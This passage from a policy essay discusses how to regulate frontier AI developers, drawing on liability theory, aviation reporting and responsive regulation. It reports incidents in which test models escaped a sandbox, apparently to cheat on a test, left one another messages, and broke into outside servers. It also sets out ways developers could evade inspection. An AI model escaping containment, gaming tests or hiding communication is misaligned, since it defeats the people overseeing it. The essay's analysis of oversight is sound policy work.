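Removing the cap solves the problem only up to the value of the company. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may be considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on making it safe.

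In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *L* is the whole loss from an accident. A risk-neutral company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so it spends less on care.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and a $500 million safeguard would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by $1 billion. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $100 million, and a purely self-interested developer would not buy it.

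A negligence rule can give a developer more reason to buy a safeguard than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than proper care. If the developer in the example had $30 billion and were a knave, the safeguard would still save it only $300 million under strict liability, and it would not buy the safeguard. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as proper care, buying it would remove the developer's entire expected liability of $600 million, so it would buy. But the developer with $10 billion would not buy the safeguard under either rule, and courts may struggle to say what proper care is for a new kind of model.

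Insurance alone does not fill the gap. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay, so he may choose not to insure. Shavell found that when companies do insure, the effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily confirm that a nuclear plant has a safety device, but it has more trouble judging how well the operators were trained, so an insured owner has less reason to train them. An AI developer's insurer could likewise check that a filter is running, but would struggle to tell how thoroughly the developer had looked for ways around it.

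*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that affect the choice between penalties after harm and rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know more about the risks than governments do, which favours liability. But a developer might be unable to pay for the harm, or might escape a lawsuit because the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker. Both possibilities favour rules in advance. Running costs matter less because there are only a few companies to oversee. On balance, the larger the possible disaster, the stronger the case for checking a model before anyone uses it.

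### What a regime built for knaves contains

A written rule restrains people only if someone has a reason to enforce it. James Madison called such rules "parchment barriers", and Vermeule traces the problem through American constitutional history. A regime built for knaves is therefore meant to make evidence hard to hide and breaches unprofitable for the people who commit them. These measures work less well against a malicious developer.

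| Measure | Effect on a knave | What a malicious developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory access for outside testers, including to models in internal use | It cannot choose which results outsiders see | Submit one model and secretly use another |
| Tamper-resistant evidence, such as logs that staff cannot alter unnoticed | Lying becomes harder and riskier | Work on equipment that keeps no logs |
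| Surprise inspection | It has to comply all the time, not only on the day of a visit | Move the work to a site that inspectors do not know about |
| Pre-release approval | It earns nothing from a model until it passes | Never apply, and use or leak the model |
| Personal liability for executives | The person who signs a false report risks their own money or freedom | Accept the punishment, or leave the country |

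Personal liability responds to Hume's worry that honour weakens in a group, because it makes one person answerable for a decision that hundreds helped to make. Hume also noticed that private interest can divide a group. The House of Commons in his day had the power to take over the whole constitution. He thought it held back because the Crown had jobs to give away, and individual members gained more by supporting the Crown than by enlarging the power of the House. A government that pays employees to report their company's breaches uses the same method. This can work even if the employees aren't honest, as long as some of them value the reward more than their employer's success.

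None of this stops a developer whose leaders would rather go to prison than comply. To stop such a company, a government has to control its chips, buildings and electricity.

### What an overseer can check without trust

Physical things are also the easiest to verify. Scher and Thiergart considered how two rival states could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI, assuming that a well-funded government was trying to cheat. Many of their methods would work on companies too. In the simplest, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also report their location, using the time a signal takes to reach servers in known places, though someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

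Confirming that the chips are not training a large model is harder. A data centre could keep a register of what every chip has done, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trust. Another approach is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to answer users' questions but not to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check this without seeing the company's code. But developers are learning to spread training across many sites, so a dishonest developer might combine several groups of about 5,000 chips, each too small to attract attention.

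The main trick to prevent in safety tests is substituting another model for the one customers use. Some chips can create a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, which could confirm that the right model is being tested. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state. They also pointed out that the science of testing was immature, so inspectors might confirm that they had the right model and still not know whether it was dangerous.

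Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart described in November 2024 needed years of development. A government overseeing companies on its own territory has an easier task, since it can send in inspectors and compel staff to answer questions. They expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim. Even so, verification without trust works best for quantities such as the number of chips, which are only a rough guide to danger. An overseer who presumes the worst can be fairly sure how much computing a company has used, but much less sure that the resulting model is safe.

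### Rules that a bad provider would choose to avoid

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme meant to make knaves exclude themselves. An AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence limits what the provider can earn, depending on how its system performs on test data. The regulator designs the menu so that a compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one licence, while a provider whose system breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back the fee under any of them. A provider that knows its system breaks the rules therefore stays out of the market.

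In the simplest version, a developer earns the maximum if its system passes the test and nothing if it fails. One experiment used a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, so the test can pass a bad system at most 6% of the time, because 6% of 250 is 15. The required accuracy rises with the money at stake. If the fee were $15 million and a developer could earn $15 billion, the test could pass a bad system at most once in a thousand times.

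Singh and colleagues proved that such a menu exists only if any random mixture of forbidden behaviours is also forbidden, and the set of forbidden behaviours is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Checklists usually break the first condition. Suppose a system must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 90% of those about hacking. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 82% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 91% in both subjects and pass, without having improved either model. The regulator can forbid such mixtures, but it will then turn away some providers that meet the rules. It can instead set a single minimum for a weighted average of the two rates, but this may hide a serious weakness in one subject.

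In a test on photographs of birds, the scheme distinguished a model that relied on the background, such as water behind a waterbird, from one that relied on it less. The second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the first never earned back its fee. This test was very different from overseeing frontier AI. The theory assumes that providers are rational and know whether their own systems comply, and that the regulator sees only the systems' outputs. A careless developer may wrongly believe that its model complies, pay the fee and release it. A malicious one can accept losing the fee. The scheme also depends on test data that resemble real use, so it is poorly suited to a catastrophe that one user in many millions might attempt.

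### What suspicion costs

A saint that waits for approval loses the same $50 million that tempts a knave to ship early. Rivals may earn some of that money, so the public loses less than the company does, but customers have to wait as well. Brennan and Buchanan accept that strict rules bind good people too, and admit that a constitutional ban on budget deficits might stop a far-sighted politician from steadying the economy. Buchanan once asked his fellow economist Richard Musgrave whether he would muzzle a pet tiger. By Buchanan's account, which Farrant and Paganelli quote, Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Farrant and Paganelli add that, unlike a muzzle, a rule needs officials to enforce it, and those officials may be knaves themselves.

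Companies that expect punishment are likely to fight. They can challenge each demand for documents and each refusal of approval in court, and their lawyers may advise staff to write down as little as they can about possible dangers. A slow case suits a company that faces only a fine, because it can keep selling in the meantime, but if it needs approval before it can sell, delay hurts it and it will press officials to decide quickly in its favor. Officials may give in when the country seems to be under threat. Vermeule argues that in emergencies American judges have often relaxed strict limits on presidential power, and a government that feared losing an AI race to a rival state could likewise relax its own approval rules.

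The need to prove a breach in court also affects what the rules cover. An official can easily show that a company filed a report late or left out a test, but can much less easily show that staff ran a test half-heartedly because they did not want to find anything. Rules written with prosecution in mind will therefore tend to focus on reports and deadlines, and a company acting in bad faith can comply with them while running the weakest tests they allow.

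Presuming the worst also means spending effort on companies that would have complied anyway. If nine developers in ten would have, and inspectors divide their time equally, nine-tenths of the work goes to companies that did not need deterring. The inspectors cannot skip these companies because they don't know which ones they are. Some of the visits will still be useful, since even willing companies make mistakes, but an inspector who has come to look for fraud may not have the skills to spot those mistakes.

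## The case for presuming carelessness

People who would presume carelessness argue that most serious failures come from organisations that meant no harm. Trust does not prevent such failures, because a company cannot disclose a danger it has not noticed. The threat of a fine does little either, because people who do not know they are breaking a rule will not consider the penalty. On this view, an overseer should worry less about whether a developer is honest and more about whether it can do what it promised.

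Nobody knows what share of AI failures come from carelessness. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists six ways in which AI causes harm, drawing on a public database of incidents. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. Only harm by design necessarily involves the people who built the system, but a careless developer can make the other two easier without wanting either.

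### Slips, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes between slips, mistakes and violations. A slip is a failure to carry out a good plan, as when a nurse reaches for one bottle and picks up the one next to it. A mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended, as when a doctor correctly gives the treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have. In a violation, a person knowingly breaks a rule, usually without wanting any harm, as when a driver speeds because everyone on that road does.

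AI companies provided examples of a slip, a mistake and a violation in 2025. The slip came in July, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages. xAI said that an update had left outdated code running for 16 hours, which led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. The mistake came in April, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements looked good, and none of them measured flattery. The violation came in May, when somebody at xAI changed Grok's instructions without going through the company's review process, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. All three explanations come from the companies, which had good reason to prefer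 innocent ones.

The differences affect what an overseer can usefully do. A fine might deter the employee who bypassed the review, because he knew what he was doing. OpenAI's staff would not have learned from a fine that they needed to measure flattery, though they might have learned it from training. Training does little to prevent slips. Experts make them too, often because the task is so familiar that they have stopped thinking about it. Reason also stressed that the person who makes the final error usually inherits problems from managers who set the deadlines, chose the equipment and decided how many people to hire.

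### How NASA got used to a warning

A group can also become so used to a danger that nobody feels they are taking a risk. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the decision to launch, she believed that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that they had followed the rules.

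Engineers first found a damaged ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated, worked out how much of a ring could burn away before the joint failed, and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe landing made it easier to accept damage again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat as normal what they would once have seen as a warning.

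On the freezing night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA's managers asked for proof that cold was the problem. The engineers had seen serious damage on that coldest flight, but they had also seen damage on a warm one. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

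Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against launching, maintained that his managers gave in to an important customer. Vaughan did not deny the pressure, but she thought the schedule had long since become part of how everyone at NASA judged risk. If she was right, neither trust nor fear of punishment would have helped much, because managers who sincerely believed the joint was safe enough would have told an overseer so and expected no punishment. NASA continued to accept known problems even after the public inquiry into Challenger. In 2003, seventeen years after that accident, it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the craft during launch.

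### Competence, checklists and second opinions

The bluntest remedy is a minimum competence requirement, which bars people from dangerous work until they show they can do it. Operators of American nuclear reactors have to pass the regulator's examination. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to have security staff on call and working monitors on its test systems before it tests a model that is good at hacking. But governments would have to define competence in a field whose experts are still working out what it requires.

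Checklists reduce slips because people no longer have to rely on memory. Atul Gawande, Alex Haynes and their colleagues tried a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then told its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 of those hospitals before and after they adopted the lists, and in 2014 reported no significant fall in deaths, although nearly all the hospitals said they were using them. This is probably because a hospital can order its staff to tick the boxes but cannot so easily make them stop and talk to each other. An AI developer could likewise complete a safety checklist without its staff having the discussions the list is meant to prompt.

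A second review is better suited to catching mistakes, because a fresh reviewer may not share the assumption that misled the first person. It works only if the reviewer can start again from the evidence. NASA reviewed every launch at several levels beforehand, but the people at the top mostly saw summaries of the engineering judgement made at the bottom, so they had little basis for questioning it.

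### Inspectors who arrive at random

Inspectors can also point out hazards that managers have stopped seeing. It is hard to measure how much this helps, because inspectors often visit after an accident, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway. Random inspections avoid this problem, and between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety agency inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the randomly inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms in the same industries and regions.

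The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so logged injuries can rise after an inspection even when actual injuries don't. At inspected firms, annual injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to uninspected firms. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They detected no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness. Inspected firms were slightly more likely to survive, though the difference could have been chance.

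The agency chose the inspected firms by lottery, but the researchers did not have the full list it drew from and had to find the comparison firms themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate. The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, a result that just missed statistical significance. The effect of inspections is probably real but may be considerably smaller than the California figures.

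Inspectors in both studies could visit without evidence of bad intent. But these were enforcement visits, and the California inspectors could issue penalties as well as advice, so the results do not show that advice alone would have worked. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety afterwards. Scholz also attributed the earlier American findings to managers' attention.

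An inspector who visits every frontier AI developer would see failures that each company keeps to itself, and could warn one company about a weakness that had already caused problems at another. This would be useful even if the inspector knew less than the developer about any particular model.

### How aviation gets people to report their own errors

Even frequent inspections fail to catch most near misses, and the people involved have little reason to report them if they expect punishment. Under *just culture*, an approach developed in aviation and medicine, an organisation tries to solve this by deciding in advance which conduct deserves punishment. In the version popularised by David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, the organisation consoles someone who made an honest error and looks for the flaw in the system that allowed it. It coaches someone who took a risk without recognising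 it, perhaps because everyone else was taking the same shortcut. It punishes someone who saw a serious and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway. Reason recommended asking whether a similarly qualified person in the same position might well have done the same, in which case blaming the individual achieves little.

The United States has run an aviation reporting scheme on similar principles for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a programme to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 the FAA has paid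 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can send reports to NASA, which has received roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. At least two analysts read each report, and they may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof that they reported. If a report reveals a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes anonymized reports in a searchable database.

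The FAA may not use the report as evidence against the reporter. If it discovers the violation some other way, for example from radar, it can still put the violation on the reporter's record but will waive the fine or suspension, provided the case meets all of these conditions.

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Breaking a rule to save time and then escaping the penalty by owning up |
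| It involved no crime | Using a report to escape punishment for smuggling |
| It involved no accident | Using a report to soften the consequences of a crash |
| It did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence | Staying in the cockpit when unfit to fly |
| The FAA has found no other violation by the same person in the past five years | Using the waiver again and again |
| The person reported within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it | Waiting to see whether the FAA opens a case |

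The protection for the report itself does not cover accidents or crimes either, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

A dishonest pilot gains little from the waiver, because the violations most worth committing are deliberate and it does not cover those. He could claim that a deliberate violation was accidental, and might get away with it where the evidence is thin, but not a second time if the FAA has recorded the first violation within the past five years. By accepting this small risk, the government learns of thousands of errors that nobody would otherwise have admitted. The reports cannot be used to measure how common each error is, because people choose whether to submit them.

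Copying the scheme for AI would be harder for at least two reasons. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others, but a description of an incident at a frontier developer may identify the company and even the team. The FAA's waiver also does not stop an employer from punishing someone who reports. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who allege that it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company denies this and says that they mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is accurate, the dismissals may well make colleagues hesitate to report a near miss. A scheme for AI staff would need to protect them from their company as well as from the government.

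### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had many near misses in 2026 before one of its tests caused serious damage outside the company. In July it was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had relaxed the usual safeguards to see what they could do. The models escaped, apparently looking for ways to cheat on the test, and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

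Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible. A developer acting in bad faith would not have planned it this way. OpenAI also disclosed its part on 21 July, although the harm was far below the level at which state laws would have required a report.

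The earlier warnings resemble the shuttle's damaged rings. In late May an OpenAI team noticed that models in training were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission, but it shut nothing down. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about related activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, the security team fixed the weaknesses it had found. Testing soon resumed, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July alarm did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

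*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the holes. The employee added that OpenAI did not monitor its test systems by default, although it carefully monitored the models its own staff used for coding. This looks a lot like normalisation of deviance, since models kept escaping and the tests continued after each attempted fix. However, this interpretation rests on one employee's account and on documents that OpenAI chose to publish.

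One of the earlier incidents affected outsiders. Nolan (2026) reports that a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own for long periods, hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters found out. As with the United crew's narrow escape in 1974, people inside one company knew about a near miss that might have alerted everybody else. Anthropic also discovered that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. After the attack on Hugging Face, both Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. When several companies fail in much the same way, the cause is less likely to be the bad character of one of them.

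OpenAI mostly assumes carelessness in its own remedies. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and that work will stop automatically if nobody resolves it. The automatic stop removes the decision that on-call staff got wrong in June. OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. But it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the missed warnings of May and June fell outside their review. METR now wants companies to log all such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR would also like independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

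### When a company chooses to be careless

A company decides how much care to take, so some carelessness is deliberate. OpenAI may be an example. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to complain that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's republication of the report (2026), executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the workers saw no new safeguards. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and takes every such concern seriously.

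Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, blame OpenAI's management for the incident itself. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" treats a series of management decisions as bad luck. By their count, 64 days passed between the first warning in May and the day OpenAI found the last copy of the research model still running.

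If executives knew about a serious risk and accepted it to meet a release date, just culture would treat them as reckless. An American court distinguished recklessness from accident in 1982. A Western Airlines captain had landed at the wrong town in Wyoming, reported it to NASA and asked the FAA to waive his suspension. The court refused, comparing someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. The second person doesn't want the coffee to spill, but has chosen not to be careful. Similarly, an engineer who misreads an alarm deserves help, while an executive who turns down a request for better monitoring to save a week may deserve a penalty.

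Some spending decisions are honest mistakes, though. Executives who have watched a dozen escapes end harmlessly may sincerely expect the same of the next one, as NASA's managers did with the space shuttle's O-rings. To outsiders, this can look just like a calculated decision that safety costs too much.

An overseer often doesn't have to decide whether a developer is careless or is skimping on safety to save money. Suppose the law required working monitors on every system where a developer tests dangerous abilities, and an automatic stop when nobody answers an alarm. A careless developer would then have a safeguard it might otherwise have forgotten, and a developer trying to save money could no longer do so by leaving it out, because an inspector can check whether the monitors are running. But such rules cover only the precautions that somebody has thought to write down. A company that wants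 to save money will skimp on everything else, so the overseer still needs to deter it with penalties large enough to affect its budget.

Punishing executives who ignore warnings also gives them a reason to avoid receiving any. They can tell staff to raise concerns by telephone instead of in writing, or skip the most worrying tests. The overseer therefore has to require developers to look for danger. Developers would have to record each alarm, who saw it and what they decided, and would face a penalty for having no record even if nothing went wrong.

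Records like these would also help after an incident. Several state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee are investigating what happened at OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues warn them against starting with why the models behaved as they did, because the company can then present the incident as new and unforeseeable. The investigators would learn more about whether OpenAI was careless or reckless by finding out who read the employees' emails and what else those people knew when they decided to carry on.

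## The case for starting with trust and escalating on evidence

An overseer can begin by treating a developer as willing to comply, then become stricter each time the company's conduct gives it reason to. This approach appeals to people who accept that outsiders cannot tell a well-meaning developer from an unscrupulous one in advance. The philosopher Philip Pettit worked out what kinds of control such an overseer should use, and Ayres and Braithwaite worked out the order.

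### Pettit's three principles

Pettit objects to designing institutions around the worst possible person. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design*, explains that Pettit thinks most people are willing to follow reasonable rules, though anyone can become corrupt. Pettit therefore designs institutions for ordinary people and keeps some measures in reserve for villains.

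His first principle is to screen people and options before threatening anyone. In a lawsuit, for example, each side can reject a juror who has a stake in the result. Nobody accuses the juror of dishonesty, and the court does not have to watch or punish her. Screening can also add people or options, as when a parliament invites experts to speak. An overseer of AI developers could bar anyone who owns shares in a developer from judging its test results, or insist that an outside expert attend the meeting that decides on a release.

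The second principle is to use sanctions that do not insult people who would have complied anyway. For instance, a duty to log every dangerous test applies to all developers and implies nothing bad about any of them. Pettit worries that heavy threats lead decent people to start calculating their own advantage, a claim that can be tested with experiments.

Pettit's third principle is to reserve harsh sanctions for people who repeatedly behave as knaves. These sanctions must be strong enough to deter someone with no conscience without threatening or offending everyone else. This is hard because conscientious developers will see the same penalties in the law. His solution is a scale of increasingly tough sanctions, which he takes from Ayres and Braithwaite.

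### The enforcement pyramid

Under Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves to increasingly severe penalties if persuasion fails. They draw these steps as a pyramid because they expect most regulation to happen at the bottom, through persuasion.

An inspector who finds a problem first explains what is wrong and agrees a plan with the manager to fix it. If the manager does nothing, the regulator sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the company's licence, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. The regulator takes a harsher step only when the previous one has failed, and returns to milder ones once the company complies.

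Intermediate penalties matter because a regulator with only one drastic power can seldom use it. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives the example of taking a television station off the air. No politician would support that for an ordinary offence, so the station has little to fear. A range of penalties also discourages stalling. A company saves money while it haggles over a safety rule and may win concessions, but it gains much less if each month of delay brings a larger penalty and more inspections.

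The theory's boldest claim is that bigger penalties at the top lead to more persuasion at the bottom. It grew out of a study of 96 Australian regulators, in which Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky noticed that some agencies had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". The study did not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its powers may have no need to, or it may be too timid or too friendly with the industry to use them.

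Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer called Smith to show how a penalty can work without being mentioned. While filling in his tax return, Smith thinks of a way to cheat. He remembers that cheats get into trouble, then that he is an honest man, and drops the idea without working out the odds of getting caught. A month later an auditor finds an innocent mistake in the return and treats him as a crook, and Smith now cares only about beating the auditor.

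The harsh penalties at the top of the pyramid also reassure companies that never face them. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the government credibly threatened the dishonest 5%. These figures are one administrator's impressions, but they fit what AI developers say about holding back while rivals carry on.

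### The game beneath the pyramid

Scholz had reached a similar conclusion by treating regulation as a game. In each round, a company either complies fully or evades by doing as little as possible. The regulator either cooperates, by offering advice and time, or enforces strictly. The table uses the scores that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, with the company's score first.

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
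|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the regulator does, the company scores more in that round by evading. The regulator likewise scores more by being strict, since it can get extra work from a company that complies. If both do so, they get 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had.

A tit-for-tat regulator cooperates in the first round and then copies what the company did in the previous round. Suppose it faces a purely self-interested company, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. The company can expect 30 points if it always complies, 14 if it always evades, and about 26 if it alternates. It therefore complies, and the regulator also gets 30. A regulator that always cooperated would get nothing, because the company would evade every time. A regulator that was always strict would get 10, because the company would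 earn nothing by complying fully and so would evade.

This last result depends on the assumption that even a strict regulator cannot make full compliance worthwhile for a company. If a regulator could detect every breach and impose a fine larger than the gain, it could control a knave with fines alone. The game describes the more common case, in which strict officials can enforce the letter of a rule but cannot make a company look hard for dangers.

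The game also has to be likely to continue. With these scores, the company does better by evading if the chance of another round falls below two in three. Someone who smuggles goods through a foreign airport once has no later rounds to consider. Frontier developers release models every few months, so they would deal with a regulator repeatedly. But a developer that thought its next model would settle the race with its rivals might treat that release as the last round.

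The regulator also has to notice evasion before it can respond. If there is a 90% chance of another round, the regulator must catch about three-quarters of evasions to make compliance the company's best choice. Below that rate, the company does better by evading whenever the regulator trusts it and complying for one round each time it is caught. Heavier penalties can make up for weaker detection, which is one reason to have severe penalties available. False alarms are also a problem. Researchers who added errors to Axelrod's game found that two tit-for-tat players could get stuck punishing each other, and that a player who sometimes overlooked a breach did better. An AI overseer could reasonably overlook an occasional late report, but hardly a stolen model.

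Finally, companies must believe that the regulator would use its top penalties. Baldwin and Black point out that some penalties are too severe to use, such as taking away a major utility's licence. A regulator can bluff for a while. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors, found that they hinted at terrible consequences from prosecution when the actual fines were trivial. Bluffing is riskier against an AI company that can afford to challenge any penalty in court.

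### A pyramid for a frontier developer

Suppose an inspector finds that a developer is testing dangerous abilities on several systems without the monitors the law requires. The regulator might proceed as follows.

| Rung | What the regulator does | What takes it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explains the risk, offers technical help and agrees a date for installing monitors | The date passes without a good reason |
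| Warning letter | Sends the board a written finding and a deadline, and inspects more often | Unmonitored tests continue |
| Civil penalty | Fines the company for each day of unmonitored testing | The company pays and carries on |
| Criminal prosecution | Charges the company, or executives who knowingly broke the rule | The company hides tests or repeats the offence |
| Suspension | Stops testing, internal use and release of the models concerned | The company defies the order |
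| Loss of licence | Bars the company from frontier development and has its computing power cut off | |

A careless developer would probably go no further than the second rung, if somebody at the company could install the monitors once the inspector pointed out the gap. Fines and prosecutions are meant for the knave, and the last two rungs could also stop a malicious developer. Suspending one model is likely to be a more useful threat than closing the company, because a government may be reluctant to shut down a developer whose models its own departments and hospitals use.

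Moving up the pyramid takes time, though. Less than two months passed between the first warnings at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that allowed a month for persuasion and another for the warning letter would still have been at the warning-letter stage when the attack happened.

Ayres and Braithwaite draw a second pyramid for whole industries. At the bottom, companies regulate themselves. On the next level, called enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, and the government approves them and punishes companies that break them. The top two levels are detailed government rules, with punishment at officials' discretion on the lower level and automatic punishment on the higher. Safety frameworks would suit enforced self-regulation well, since developers have already written them. An official could then reject a framework in which the company only promised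 to "consider" a pause.

### What the studies found

Makkai and Braithwaite ran the best-known tests in Australian nursing homes. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), they asked the managers of 410 homes how likely the authorities were to detect a violation, how likely they were to punish it and how severe the punishment would be. They compared the answers with the managers' own accounts of their compliance and with official inspection records. Managers who thought detection was likely did somewhat better on both measures, which gave partial support to the idea that expecting detection deters violations. How likely or severe they thought punishment would be made no difference. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994) used data from inspections of the same homes between 1988 and 1990 and again found partial support for the effect of expected detection.

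These results are a problem both for controlling companies through fear and for responsive regulation. If managers do not respond to the severity of a punishment, it is hard to see why the threat of a terrible one at the top of the pyramid would make them listen to persuasion at the bottom. A defender of responsive regulation can reply that the Australian authorities had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the study could not show how managers would respond to a wider one. Nursing homes are also small organisations, many run by nurses, and the people who run AI companies may weigh penalties more carefully.

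Another 1994 paper by Makkai and Braithwaite is more encouraging. They found that homes complied better after visits from inspectors who made their disapproval plain but treated managers with respect than after visits from inspectors who humiliated managers or simply sympathised with them. The inspectors were not randomly assigned, so the homes may have differed in other ways. The finding is also about how inspectors behaved during a visit, and does not show what happens when a regulator escalates to tougher measures.

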